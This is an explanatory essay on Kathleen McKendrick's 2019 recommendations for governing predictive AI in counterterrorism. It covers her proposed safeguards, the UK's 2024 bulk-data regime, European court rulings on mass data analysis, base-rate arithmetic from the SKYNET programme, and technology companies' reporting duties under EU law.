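# Kathleen McKendrick's recommendations for governing AI in counterterrorism

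## What safeguards did McKendrick propose for state use of predictive AI?

In counterterrorism, predictive AI is machine learning that builds a model from data and uses it to estimate who may be involved in terrorism, or where and when an attack may come. Kathleen McKendrick's research paper *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, published in August 2019 by Chatham House, a policy institute in London, examines the terms under which a liberal democracy might use it. McKendrick was then a British army major and chartered engineer who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, trained NATO personnel in counterterrorism in Ankara, and spent 2017–18 as a visiting research fellow at Chatham House. The institute takes no positions of its own, so the recommendations are hers alone. She states the main conditions briefly in the conclusion and the others in a chapter on opportunities and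 risks.

### From known suspects to whole populations

Security services have traditionally started from a known suspect or a partly discovered plot and worked outwards to other people. To obtain data about someone, an agency needed a link between that person and an existing investigation. Machine learning makes it plausible for an agency to analyse the routine activity of an entire population and look for whatever sets a small group apart. This would use bulk data, meaning data about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to the authorities. It would include records of who contacted whom, internet connections, locations, purchases and social media activity. One reported American programme, SKYNET, sorted the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan to look for terrorist couriers. In Britain, an official review after four attacks in 2017 called for a "step change"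 in the use of data to find suspects the services did not yet know.

McKendrick also wants better prediction because it could spare most people from intrusive surveillance. A shortage of staff used to protect them, but facial recognition and software that can interpret private messages remove that protection. Once a state can watch everyone, she argues, much depends on how it decides whom to watch, and a good model could help it direct intrusive measures at only a few people. This works only if agencies give up other intrusive practices in exchange. McKendrick suggests that early filtering could replace the blanket retention of data, but she does not make this one of her conditions.

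### Limits on access and limits on use

McKendrick mainly criticises existing law for regulating mostly which data agencies may obtain, and not how they may use them. Limits on access can be arbitrary. Many states give their agencies wider powers over foreign communications than over domestic ones. This distinction once protected citizens from politically motivated surveillance, but a message between two people in the same country may now pass through a server abroad because that route is quicker. Technical limits are no better as a safeguard. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, can analyse only a small percentage of international communications, but that percentage was not chosen to protect rights.

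Limits on access to data weaken predictive models, since developers need data to build them. McKendrick therefore proposes giving agencies broader access to the "less intrusive" parts of data about the public, including their own countries' citizens, with strict conditions on every later step in its use. She admits that this would be a large change, because liberal democracies would have to accept the wholesale collection and analysis of portions of their citizens' data. By her account, they were not then considering this for counterterrorism.

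McKendrick's legal argument is stronger than her technical one. A court cannot decide whether an agency needs certain data unless it knows what the agency will do with them, so any test of necessity should include rules on use. McKendrick herself later qualifies the technical claim that more data make better models, citing the RAND analyst John Hollywood on the diminishing returns from extra data in predictive policing. She proposes testing whether each additional source improves the predictions. She never lists the kinds of data that count as less intrusive, though her proposal depends on that category.

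### The conditions

McKendrick says an agency must validate a model, testing its accuracy and fairness, before using it. Her evidence comes from criminal justice, where agencies had bought software on trust. In 2013, Desmarais and Singh reviewed the risk-assessment tools of US correctional agencies and found that most had been evaluated in only one or two American studies, often by the tools' developers. ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. A single accuracy figure can hide such a difference, so McKendrick asks for separate results for subgroups. She also wants measures of recall (the share of real cases that a model finds) and precision (the share of flagged cases that are real). An overseer could use these figures to tell a working model from a "fishing expedition",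 a phrase she takes from a German court's judgment on a data-screening operation.

A counterterrorism model that had to pass a test before deployment, and that changed only through controlled updates, might perform less well than the many successful commercial systems that keep learning while in use. McKendrick accepts this for the sake of using AI fairly. Obtaining the test data is a harder problem. Developers need historical records about real people to find out whether a model works, so the intrusion happens before anyone can show that it serves a purpose. She would permit such experiments only where there is a reasonable chance of a useful result, but she does not say who would judge that chance.

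Her next condition is that software alone should make the first pass through the data, and no person should look at a record until the software flags it. This is because a machine that collects, analyses and deletes a record intrudes less on its subject than a human reader does, or at least less than an archive that officials may search later. McKendrick calls this "not a straightforward question", because the answer varies with the type of data and analysis, and the courts had not settled it. Automation may also do harm that isn't visible in any individual record. If everyone feels watched all the time, people may avoid sensitive subjects and dissenting opinions. She considers this chilling effect plausible but speculative, and leaves governments to anticipate it when they design their controls.

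McKendrick describes the output of any predictive system as "possibility, not proof". When the software flags someone, an official looks at the case and may authorise an investigation. Only any evidence which that investigation produces could support a coercive or restrictive measure. She is responding to the fear of "pre-crime", in which the state punishes people for what a computer predicts they will do, and to the milder worry that officials will gradually accept weaker grounds for acting because more data are available.

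McKendrick says that a human must decide on any intervention and must understand the model's capabilities and limits. An official cannot repeat a comparison that software has made across millions of records, so human review cannot confirm the pattern. The official can, however, examine the person whom the software has flagged, look for context that the model lacks, and remember that an adversary may have tried to deceive the system. McKendrick notes that the quality of this review varies with the operator's training and the way the system presents its results, but she sets no standard for either. The choice of intervention also matters. She cites an evaluation of a Chicago police programme, begun in 2013 to identify vulnerable individuals, which criticised what the police did with the predictions more than the predictions themselves.

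The remaining conditions protect the data. McKendrick expects strong pressure towards functional creep, in which a power or dataset justified for one purpose comes to be used for others. Her example is the New York City Police Department's Domain Awareness System, which combines feeds from 3,000 surveillance and number-plate cameras with other sensors. The department installed the system to counter terrorism and often promoted it as a counterterrorism tool, but a 2017 appraisal by Levine, Tisch and colleagues gave very few examples of that use. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the system had an automated alert for the bombers' vehicle, but officers elsewhere intercepted the vehicle before it could reach New York. The system also flagged several suspicious packages, all false alarms. The department ordinarily used it to deal with general crime.

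McKendrick suggests opening a counterterrorism dataset only to pre-authorised models, so that analysts could not search it for a name themselves. This would stop a detective from using the data in a burglary case, for example, and would give the public a clearer idea of how it is used. She says only that the restriction "might be" an appropriate measure, whereas she states without reservation that a model's output must not be treated as proof.

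McKendrick also proposes audit trails, access records and different levels of access for different users. She asks at what point these technical controls could replace the barriers to sharing between intelligence agencies and the police, which exist so that powers meant for the security services stay with them. Because an audit trail records misuse rather than blocking it, the substitution is safe only if somebody independent reads the logs. She does not rely on anonymisation, because researchers have repeatedly linked anonymous records back to named people.

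Finally, McKendrick proposed that an agency keep access to a dataset only while it drew "sufficient predictive value" from those specific data, and that it retire any model that did not predict well enough. This is the most original of the conditions. The agency would have to keep proving that its access was justified, which gives the measurements from validation a continuing use. How strict the condition is depends entirely on what counts as sufficient.

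### One regime, several stores of data

McKendrick proposed a single set of rules for state use of predictive AI. Police forces, border agencies and intelligence services had adopted predictive tools separately, under laws not written for the purpose. The government would also oversee companies, which might have a statutory duty to report. Common rules would make regulation more coherent and help the state direct resources towards people who pose a threat or are at risk of being drawn into terrorism.

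A single regime would not require pooling all the data, because different holders could keep their own datasets, run models on them in place, and send only the results to a central body for testing and integration. This would avoid the most obvious danger of centralisation, a single archive about everyone that a future government could use for other purposes. The central body would still hold the list of people the models had flagged, and that list may matter more to those people than the raw data.

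McKendrick concedes that her proposal would lose some benefits of separate agencies with separate sources, which can check one another's conclusions and whose separation limits the damage when one errs or abuses its powers. She replies that poor intelligence sharing had already undermined much of this benefit. She also recognises the discomfort of handling terrorists and people merely vulnerable to radicalisation in the same system, but thinks a model that could distinguish the two groups well enough could keep them apart and demonstrate that it did so. It might also replace duties to report worrying behaviour, which can damage trust between individuals. This is the most speculative part of the proposal, because it depends on a neutral and trusted system that she asks the reader to imagine.

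### Transparency, oversight and redress

Secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge any counterterrorism method. As a partial remedy, McKendrick proposes publishing figures on how well a model performs while keeping its workings secret. In her hypothetical example, airport staff choose passengers for in-depth searches using a model that combines suspicious travel patterns, unusual payment methods and physical signs of unease, and the total number of searches falls by half. The authorities could tell travellers this to ease the suspicion that staff select people by race or ethnicity.

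The total number of searches can halve, as in McKendrick's example, while a minority's share of them rises. Suppose staff searched 1,000 people a week before using the model, 500 of them from an ethnic minority, and 500 people a week with it, 400 of them from that minority. The minority's share would rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Travellers worried about profiling would therefore need the rates for each group. McKendrick acknowledges in a note that bias in the underlying data is hard to remove, and the subgroup tests she recommends would give travellers those rates if agencies published the results.

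Redress is weaker still, because people who never learn that a model flagged them cannot complain about it, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people rights against fully automated decisions, exempts government agencies. McKendrick points to the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the use of covert powers. The tribunal has ruled against the government, which suggests that it is independent. But it conducts some procedures in secret, and critics say it offers limited redress, relies on trust in government institutions and is hard for the public to access. McKendrick describes it as a compromise that many people consider fair. She says only that redress "might apply" for people whose data an agency kept without reason.

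McKendrick's paper contains no plan for an independent overseer. It does not say who would appoint one, what records it could demand or whether it could shut a model down. In one passage she favours centralising the responsibility for "overseeing and acting on" the analysis with government agencies, which would leave the users of the system to supervise it. She also does not say who would set the pass mark for a model, or how high it should be. Validation, pre-authorisation and the test of continuing value all require a pass mark, and if nobody is assigned to set it, an agency could satisfy each condition by its own standard.

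### A later case: the UK's 2024 Act

Five years after the paper, the UK widened its agencies' access to some bulk data, partly for the reason McKendrick had given. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had applied the same procedure to every "bulk personal dataset", however sensitive. A Secretary of State authorised a warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, independent of the government, had to approve it (the "double lock"). According to the Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), this procedure restricted the agencies' use of machine learning, because developers need large amounts of representative data to train a model. It also impeded access to ordinary sources such as telephone directories. In his *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), Lord Anderson, a former reviewer of terrorism legislation, endorsed a lighter regime,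 provided that datasets entered it only with a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created a regime, in force since 14 October 2024, for datasets whose subjects could have "no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Decision-makers must consider the nature of the data, whether the people concerned made them public or consented to publication, whether an editor controlled the publication, and how widely the data are already known and used. Typical examples are news articles and public telephone directories. The Act therefore provides a legal test for less intrusive data, which McKendrick had not proposed.

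The head of an intelligence service, or a Crown official acting for that head, now grants the authorisation without a minister's signature. The person granting it must consider it necessary and proportionate to retain or examine the data. A Judicial Commissioner must normally approve the decision, but in urgent cases approval can follow within three working days, and a dataset needs no individual approval if it belongs to a category that a Commissioner has already approved. The Commissioner reviews only whether the expectation of privacy is low or absent, not the agency's judgment of necessity and proportionality. Authorisations last 12 months unless the agency renews them, and the agency must cancel any that are no longer necessary or proportionate.

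The scheme does include limits on use. Under the government's code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), an agency may define a category of datasets by its purpose, such as research and capability development, and then needs separate authorisation to use those datasets for anything else. That comes close to McKendrick's remedy for functional creep. But declaring a use can also widen access, because data that would not routinely qualify for the lighter regime may qualify if the agency will use them only to develop capabilities, for example by building and testing machine-learning models.

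The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees these powers, disputed part of that reasoning. In IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, agrees that the intended use is relevant but denies that building a model necessarily points to a low expectation of privacy. Depending on what the model is for, he writes, "it might actually suggest the contrary". The objection is sound, because people may care a great deal that an agency uses published photographs to train a facial recognition system, even if they care little that it holds them. IPCO also raised concerns about how the agencies had defined their first draft categories. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* went further, warning that the draft codes left room for arbitrary use and risked breaching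 the right to privacy.

The regime meets McKendrick's conditions on authorisation much better than those on models. The part of the Act that governs these datasets does not require an agency to validate a model, publish its error rates or keep analysts away from records that software has not flagged. Analysts may examine the data directly, and the Home Office describes targeted queries about individuals as the traditional value of such datasets. The permitted purposes extend to any function of an intelligence service, well beyond terrorism. The nearest equivalent to her test of continuing value is renewal every 12 months, which requires the agency to provide a justification but not to measure that value.

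The Act also regulates datasets that an agency examines while an outside organisation holds them, which resembles McKendrick's plan for models that run on separate private stores. These datasets still require the double lock, but her audit trails may be hard to apply to them. IPCO reports that auditing access to such data may often be technically impossible, or highly undesirable because a log held elsewhere would reveal whom the agency was looking for. IPCO has since begun using a framework in its inspections to identify where public authorities apply AI to investigatory powers, so the UK has an independent overseer of the kind whose design McKendrick left open. Little is known about how the lighter regime works in practice, because the report on 2024 covers only the regime's first 11 weeks and, as of August 2026, IPCO's list of *Annual Reports* included nothing later.

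## Can searching a whole population's data meet human rights law?

Human rights law lets a state interfere with most of the rights that mass data analysis affects if it can justify doing so. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which had 173 parties in July 2019, and the European Convention on Human Rights both protect privacy, freedom of thought and religion, expression and association. The Covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, but states interpret those words differently, so McKendrick takes her test mainly from the European courts.

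A measure passes that test if it has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Preventing terrorism is a legitimate aim, and a parliament can supply the legal basis by writing a clear enough law. The argument over predictive AI is therefore about necessity and proportionality. A necessary measure helps to achieve its aim and restricts rights no more than the alternatives would. A proportionate one also brings benefits that outweigh the harm to those rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, demands strict necessity, which means the state must target its surveillance, follow precise rules and have effective safeguards against abuse. A search of everyone's data is hard to describe as targeted, so critics consider it inherently disproportionate.

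### The German search for "sleepers"

Some of the 11 September 2001 attackers had lived in Germany, and afterwards the German police looked for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they act. They used electronic profiling (*Rasterfahndung*), in which public and private bodies hand over records and computers compare them with criteria. The police searched for men aged 18 to 40 who were Muslim, were or had been students, and came from a Muslim-majority country. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, universities, residents' registration offices and the Central Register of Foreigners supplied about 5.2 million records. The software matched 11,004 of them, and the authorities deleted the rest. Nationally, the police compared some 32,000 records with further data, such as lists of people with pilot's licences, but by 2006 they had not identified any sleepers.

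A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the search and won. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) permits such profiling only where specific facts indicate a danger, such as someone preparing an attack. The general threat of terrorism after 2001 did not meet this standard. The judges gave weight to the number of people affected, the absence of any suspicion against them, and the risk of stigmatising Muslims.

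McKendrick presents the case as one in which the police could not show that the search served its aim, because they had based the criteria on impressions of earlier attacks. But the judges accepted that profiling was suitable and necessary, even though it yields useful intelligence in comparatively few cases. They objected to its use without a specific danger. They considered the prospects of success, but also whether there was a factual connection between the threat and the people searched. A more accurate model would have helped the police, but they might still have lost.

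### The argument from automation

McKendrick's argument for wider access to data starts from her view that an automated first pass is less intrusive than having people read the data or keeping everyone's records. She sees tacit acceptance of this view among private companies and in the toleration of bulk interception, where agencies automatically discard much of what they collect.

Justice Haas, one of the German judges, had already argued something similar in her 2006 dissent. She thought the search had not affected the rights of people whose records the police deleted immediately. In her view, the size of the dataset even protected them, because nobody could pick out an individual until the list had shrunk to fewer than a hundred names. The majority disagreed and counted everyone whose data the search covered when weighing how severe it was.

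McKendrick then argues that an agency can measure a model's errors more easily than those of an investigator's hunches. She concludes that proportionality can rest partly on measurements of whether the analysis serves its aim and how many innocent people it exposes to scrutiny. She doesn't think these measurements can settle the matter, and she accepts that a system would probably be disproportionate if officials had to examine an unreasonable number of people it had wrongly flagged.

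Intruding less than blanket retention does not make the search McKendrick proposes lawful, because the CJEU has rejected blanket retention too. It ruled in 2016, in a judgment she cites, that EU law forbids the general retention of traffic and location data (who contacted whom, when and from where) to fight crime. The state would also have to show that it could not do as well by investigating people it had some reason to suspect.

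### SKYNET and the arithmetic of rare events

SKYNET was an American search for terrorist couriers among 55 million phone users in Pakistan. According to leaked details that McKendrick reports, the model wrongly flagged only 0.008 per cent of other users at a setting that found half of the known couriers.

That is 8 people in every 100,000, or about 4,400 among 55 million users. McKendrick gets a figure of about 15,000 by applying the rate to the whole population of Pakistan, then nearly 200 million, but the model had data on little more than a quarter of those people.

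To estimate precision, one also needs the number of couriers among the 55 million, which the paper does not give. Assume, purely for illustration, that there were 100. The model would find 50 of them and flag 4,400 other people:

Precision = 50 ÷ (50 + 4,400) ≈ 1.1 per cent

Of every 89 people on the list, 88 would not be couriers. Precision would rise to about 10 per cent if there were 1,000 couriers, also an assumed number, and fall to about 0.1 per cent if there were only 10.

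Most flags are wrong because couriers are rare. Other people outnumber them by hundreds of thousands to one, so even a very low false positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. A model that found all 100 couriers but made the same 4,400 errors would still have a precision of only 2.2 per cent. For half the names on the original list to be right, the model could wrongly flag only 50 people in 55 million, which would require a false positive rate almost 90 times lower.

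A current AI model can interpret the content of messages and combine many kinds of record, so it may well distinguish couriers from other people better than SKYNET, which had only phone metadata. But couriers are still rare, and developers still have few real cases to test a model on. If a model finds five out of ten known terrorists, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. Those ten may also be unrepresentative, because the authorities caught them by other means. McKendrick acknowledges that terrorists are few, play different roles and change their tactics. By her calculation, a male convert to Islam in the UK had a less than 0.03 per cent chance of being convicted of terrorism, and more than 90 per cent of convicted terrorists were outside that group.

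A list that is 1 per cent correct can still be useful. With 100 couriers, a user picked at random would have a 1 in 550,000 chance of being one, and a flagged user would be about 6,000 times more likely to be one. That might justify a brief check against records the agency already holds, but it would be a very poor reason to tap someone's phone, let alone detain them. Whether such a system is proportionate depends more on what officials do to the 4,400 people than on the false positive rate.

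### What the courts have decided since

McKendrick found little case law in 2019 on how automation affects proportionality. The CJEU addressed the question directly a year later in *La Quadrature du Net*. This group of cases included a challenge to a French law that required telecommunications companies to run software on their customers' traffic and location data to detect possible terrorist threats. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), EU law forbids states to require general and indiscriminate retention of such data to combat crime or protect national security, but allows exceptions when a state faces a serious threat to its national security.

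The CJEU (2020) treated the French analysis as a screening of every user and a particularly serious interference with their rights, even though the software did not at first reveal who they were. This weakens the claim that a search is unobjectionable because it is automated. A state may still use the method for a strictly limited period, against a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, if a court or independent body can review the decision and issue a binding ruling. The models must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, a person must re-examine each match before the state acts against anyone, and the authorities must regularly check that the models still work. These requirements closely resemble McKendrick's, but she wants continued access to depend on a model's predictive value, while the CJEU makes it depend on the threat.

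The judgment leaves a large gap because it covers only states that impose duties on communications companies. An agency that intercepts data directly, without the companies' help, falls outside the EU rules that the Court applied. Since Brexit, new CJEU rulings do not bind the UK.

The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned the system under which airlines send passenger records to national authorities, which compare them with databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. The Court upheld the system but interpreted the directive behind it narrowly. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the Court based this on the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined".

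McKendrick's proposal would comply with that part of the ruling, because she wants agencies to validate each model before use and to update it only in controlled steps. The Court's other reason is harder for her proposal to meet. If nobody can explain why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court. Controlling updates may not solve this, because a model can be just as opaque after its developers stop it from learning.

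The same judgment also dealt with error rates. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six matches from the passenger-data software. The Court still considered the system an appropriate means, essentially because people checked the matches. Judges may therefore tolerate quite low precision where a mistake leads to little more than a further check on the passenger. This fits McKendrick's view that the intervention matters as much as the prediction.

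The European Court of Human Rights has been more accommodating. McKendrick relied on two of its judgments from 2018. In one, the Court found the UK's bulk interception unlawful because its safeguards were weak, but did not reject bulk interception in principle. In the other, it approved Sweden's. The Court's Grand Chamber reheard both cases and replaced the judgments in May 2021. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, it again declined to prohibit bulk interception. This ruling is the strongest European support for McKendrick's argument because the Court held that intercepting communications and immediately discarding parts of them is not a particularly significant interference, and that the interference grows as the material gets closer to a human analyst.

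Yet both countries lost. The Grand Chamber required independent authorisation at the outset, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards. In the UK, a minister rather than an independent body had authorised the warrants, applications had not described the kinds of search term analysts would use, and analysts had not needed prior internal approval to use terms linked to an identifiable person. In *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, the Court found no effective review afterwards, no clear rule for destroying some intercepted material, and no duty to consider privacy before sharing intelligence with foreign partners. An independent overseer, whose design McKendrick left open, is therefore now a legal requirement. The judges were considering searches that use chosen terms, such as an email address, not models that search a population for unknown suspects.

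Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has come closest to deciding that question. In 2020 it struck down part of a power to mine the country's counterterrorism database, according to a press release on *Extended data use ("data mining") pursuant to the Counter-Terrorism Database Act* (2020). Three years later it considered laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link and analyse their stored data. Hesse used software from the American company Palantir in about 14,000 cases a year. The court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) treats such analysis as an interference with the rights of everyone whose data the police process, separate from the original collection, because it can generate new knowledge about them.

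Much of the reasoning supports regulating use. The judges held that legislators can make the interference less severe by restricting the data and the methods of analysis, and that the software's error rate matters. They agreed that a search intrudes less if it takes seconds and has no consequences for people who do not match. But they considered it particularly serious for a machine to assess how dangerous an individual is, and allowed the police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. They also barred the police from searching large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless specific grounds justify the search or rules limit its methods. McKendrick's scheme would have to qualify under the second exception, which would require much more detailed rules than she wrote.

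A later CJEU ruling gives some support to her technical safeguards. In another case brought by La Quadrature du Net, the Court ruled in April 2024 that internet addresses could be generally retained to identify people suspected of online copyright infringement, provided that companies kept the addresses strictly separate from other data. The case concerned users' identities, not predictions from their behaviour. None of these judgments approves a permanent machine-learning search of domestic data for people whom nobody suspects. *Human Rights related to AI in Counterterrorism* (2026) still found it not clear enough how human rights law governs such uses of AI.

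### Harms that accuracy does not cure

Making a model more accurate does not help people who avoid a website or a political meeting because they expect automated surveillance to detect them. McKendrick considers the evidence for such chilling effects uncertain. Some studies have reported them, but sceptics point out that after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of state surveillance in 2013, dissent continued and people shared more about themselves on social media. People certainly censored themselves under totalitarian regimes, but those regimes also had other ways of frightening them. She suggests that governments might develop models to estimate the wider social harm.

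In 2006 a majority of the Federal Constitutional Court counted possible deterrence against the search without requiring a measurement of it, reasoning that a democracy needs citizens who take part without fear. Haas disagreed, arguing that nobody would behave differently because of a comparison that took seconds. If the majority was right, McKendrick's metrics leave out a harm that courts will weigh.

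Bias can enter a model through its training data, through assumptions about travel to certain countries, or through feedback, as when a program sends police to a district and then treats the crimes they record there as evidence that the district is dangerous. McKendrick recommends testing models on subgroups but concedes that there is no agreed way to ensure fairness. One reason is that a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another when terrorists are more common in one group. Suppose one group of 10 million people includes 20 terrorist couriers and another of the same size includes 200. In both groups, a model finds half the couriers and wrongly flags 0.008 per cent of everyone else. Innocent people in the two groups run the same risk of a false flag, but about 1 per cent of the flags are right in the first group and 11 per cent in the second. An agency could measure the false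 positive rate in each group, since innocent people are plentiful, but it would rarely know of enough terrorists from a small minority to measure what share of them the model finds.

Validation raises a legal difficulty because McKendrick's test of necessity requires a causal link to a legitimate aim, and she admits that early experiments on historical records have no immediate link. She proposes allowing only promising experiments, which is sensible policy but does not fully resolve the legal problem. A legislature could make development a separate purpose with its own safeguards, as the UK partly did in 2024 for data in which people have little expectation of privacy. A law limited to such data would still exclude many of the private records most likely to reveal a terrorist network. According to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, states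 often test and use prediction systems without the public's knowledge.

Privacy International doubts that safeguards can always work as McKendrick intends. In a submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, it argued that the risks of AI in counterterrorism cannot be adequately mitigated in certain cases. It said governments should therefore not design or deploy such systems until they have shown that the systems can comply with existing human rights law. At a side event of the UN Human Rights Council's 61st session, it added that risk models can turn ordinary people into suspects without solid grounds, a claim the SKYNET figures support.

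McKendrick replies that many counterterrorism practices are open to abuse and that states manage this danger through continuous monitoring. She also expects cheap surveillance to spread whether or not anyone improves prediction. Monitoring works well against abuses that an overseer can detect and stop, such as an analyst searching for a neighbour, but less well against self-censorship or a false suspicion that the person concerned never hears about. Privacy International also wants a government to show that it can comply before it designs a system, whereas McKendrick's evidence of proportionality comes from building a model and testing it on real people's data.

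## What should technology companies do, and what may they share with the state?

The court rulings on mass data analysis bind states, but private companies hold much of the data that a predictive model would need, such as purchases, locations and messages. McKendrick observes that while governments accept fairly strict legal limits, companies have had much more freedom to use their customers' data. She gives this as one reason technology companies started so many of the publicised attempts to predict terrorism with AI. She warns that states could create a growing "deficit of accountability" if they leave too much to these companies.

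### How the gap arises

Governments have pressed companies to police their own platforms. In 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, called on internet firms to remove extremist material within two hours, and some firms were already using both staff and predictive software to find it. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, uses its "Redirect Method" to look for users of video sites who may be susceptible to Islamic State propaganda and steer them towards videos that argue against it. McKendrick says companies could also adapt their tools for detecting suicide risk to look for susceptibility to violent extremism.

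A company can therefore decide that someone is drifting towards terrorism, and act on that decision, without a warrant. European Digital Rights, an association of civil liberties groups, complained in 2011 that such arrangements gave internet companies "quasi-judicial responsibilities". It said that nobody had assessed the dangers to fundamental rights, or whether private policing was effective against crime.

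Companies also sell data, and a government may buy information that it could not lawfully collect itself, for example by intercepting calls. Corporate promises offer little protection against this. Twitter blocked government agencies from using certain commercial tools to analyse its posts, but other companies could still obtain the same data, so McKendrick considers such bans mostly rhetorical. She also accuses companies of abandoning their principles to enter large markets, citing a 2018 report that Google had reversed its opposition to censorship in China. Some companies publish transparency reports, but they choose what to disclose.

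These sales are among the best reasons to prefer limits on how agencies use data. A law that restricts only what an agency may intercept does not cover the data it buys, but limits on use can cover both intercepted and purchased data.

### The murder of Lee Rigby

In May 2013 two men murdered Lee Rigby, a British soldier, in London. According to McKendrick, a social media platform that used AI to identify accounts associated with terrorism had closed 11 accounts linked to one of the attackers. One account contained an exchange that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later described as the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack.

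McKendrick concludes from this that companies can destroy intelligence when they remove content. States may then hold data on millions of people of no interest to them while a platform deletes the records of someone dangerous.

The exchange evidently survived in some form, however, since the committee could describe it after the murder. The more basic failure was that nobody gave it to the security services in time. Preserving the contents of closed accounts would have helped only if somebody had also read them and recognised the threat, which is much harder for someone with a long queue of accounts to check than for someone who already knows about the murder.

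McKendrick suggests that common validation standards could reduce the problem, because companies and agencies that trusted each other's methods would share more. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the Rigby case very well. The platform had already closed the accounts, so a more thoroughly tested model might not have changed anything, though a rule on when to tell the police might have.

### A legal duty and common standards

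McKendrick suggests a statutory duty for companies, under government oversight, that comes close to such a rule. She links it directly to the use of predictive AI, but doesn't say what a company would have to report, how sure it would have to be, or what would happen if it didn't comply.

Finance provides a precedent, since firms there must report suspicious transactions. McKendrick notes that this obligation has encouraged them to develop AI. She does not discuss how companies will also tend to report too much if they risk a penalty only for failing to report. The police will then have to sort through the needless reports.

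Common standards would at least make it harder for suppliers to be the only judges of their own products. In 2015 a start-up called PredictifyMe claimed that its model, which used more than 170 data points, could predict suicide attacks with 72 per cent accuracy. Nobody could check the claim, and the company later collapsed. Even if it was true, the figure is of little use without the number of false alarms. By 2019 companies could already get help from Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-sponsored project, and smaller firms could use a British government tool to block extremist material. McKendrick regarded such measures as merely advisory or limited in scope.

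### Sharing across borders and between datasets

British agencies had also struggled to get data from companies abroad. McKendrick suggests that a company may be reluctant to share data because it doesn't want its home country's citizens to receive only the weaker protection that another state gives foreigners. She thinks agencies could win more cooperation by publishing assurances that their access serves a legitimate aim, their models are audited, and any interventions are proportionate.

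Trust was not the only difficulty. American law generally prevented companies from giving the content of messages directly to a foreign government, and published assurances could not have changed that. Two months after McKendrick's paper appeared, the UK and the US signed an agreement that let each country's authorities send orders for data directly to companies in the other. It took effect in October 2022. The orders had to concern specific accounts or people, so the authorities could not use them to search American companies' data for unknown suspects.

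McKendrick's plan to run models on separate datasets could allow that kind of search while companies shared only the identities of people their models flagged. She expects accuracy to improve as agencies integrate results from more sources. Suppose two companies have the same 10 million users, of whom 100 are terrorists, and each company's model finds half the terrorists and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. Each model alone would flag 50 terrorists and about 10,000 innocent people. If the models' results were independent and officials looked only at people both had flagged, the list would shrink to about 25 terrorists and 10 innocent people.

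The drawback is that officials would miss 75 of the 100 terrorists instead of 50. The example also overstates the method's benefit, because the errors of real models would overlap. A journalist who covers jihadist groups may look suspicious in both search records and phone records. The arrangement would also leave it unclear who was accountable for a mistake, since a company might run a model it had not designed and an agency might act on data it had never seen.

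### Reporting duties in EU law

McKendrick doubts that democracies should rely on companies to balance security against privacy, yet her proposal could require those companies to watch and report their users. The two positions are compatible if the law doesn't leave the important decisions to the companies. Parliament would publicly set the threshold for a report, and an independent reviewer would check how companies applied it. Government oversight alone would be weak, because the agencies that receive the reports would have little reason to object to getting too many. A duty to report could also damage the trust of users who confide in a service. McKendrick worries about this effect when the law makes individuals report one another, but doesn't discuss it for companies.

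The EU has since created two reporting duties, both much narrower than the one she had in mind. One is in Article 14(5) of its 2021 regulation on terrorist content online and applies to hosting providers, which store material for their users. A provider that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly inform the authorities that investigate or prosecute crimes in the countries concerned. If it cannot identify those countries, it must notify the contact point in the country where it is based and send the information to Europol, the EU's police agency.

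Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, goes further. When a hosting provider becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities and hand over all the relevant information it has. The duty is not limited to terrorism or imminent threats. The crime may already have happened, be under way or be "likely to take place".

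Neither provision requires a company to search its users for future terrorists, even though the words "likely to take place" refer to the future. Both duties begin when a company becomes aware of a specific threat or suspected crime. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation to monitor users, and the Act's preamble states that it provides no legal basis for profiling them to identify possible offences. The 2021 regulation also prevents authorities from imposing general monitoring or requiring a provider to use automated tools.

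This approach avoids requiring mass surveillance by law, but it gives companies a reason not to examine their users' messages, since a company that never does so has nothing to report. It is also unclear whether a company has become aware of anything if software closes an account and no employee reads its contents. Article 18 would probably have required a report about the exchange in the Rigby case if an employee had read it, but might not have otherwise.

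The 2021 regulation also addresses the destruction of intelligence more directly than validation standards would. Article 6 requires providers to keep terrorist content and related data for six months after removing the content, so that the authorities can use them to prevent or prosecute terrorist offences. The duty applies to content removed under an official order or under measures that the regulation requires. It does not clearly cover accounts that a company closes for breaking its own rules, and private exchanges could still be lost because the regulation is about material that users share with the public.

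### Two disputes in 2026

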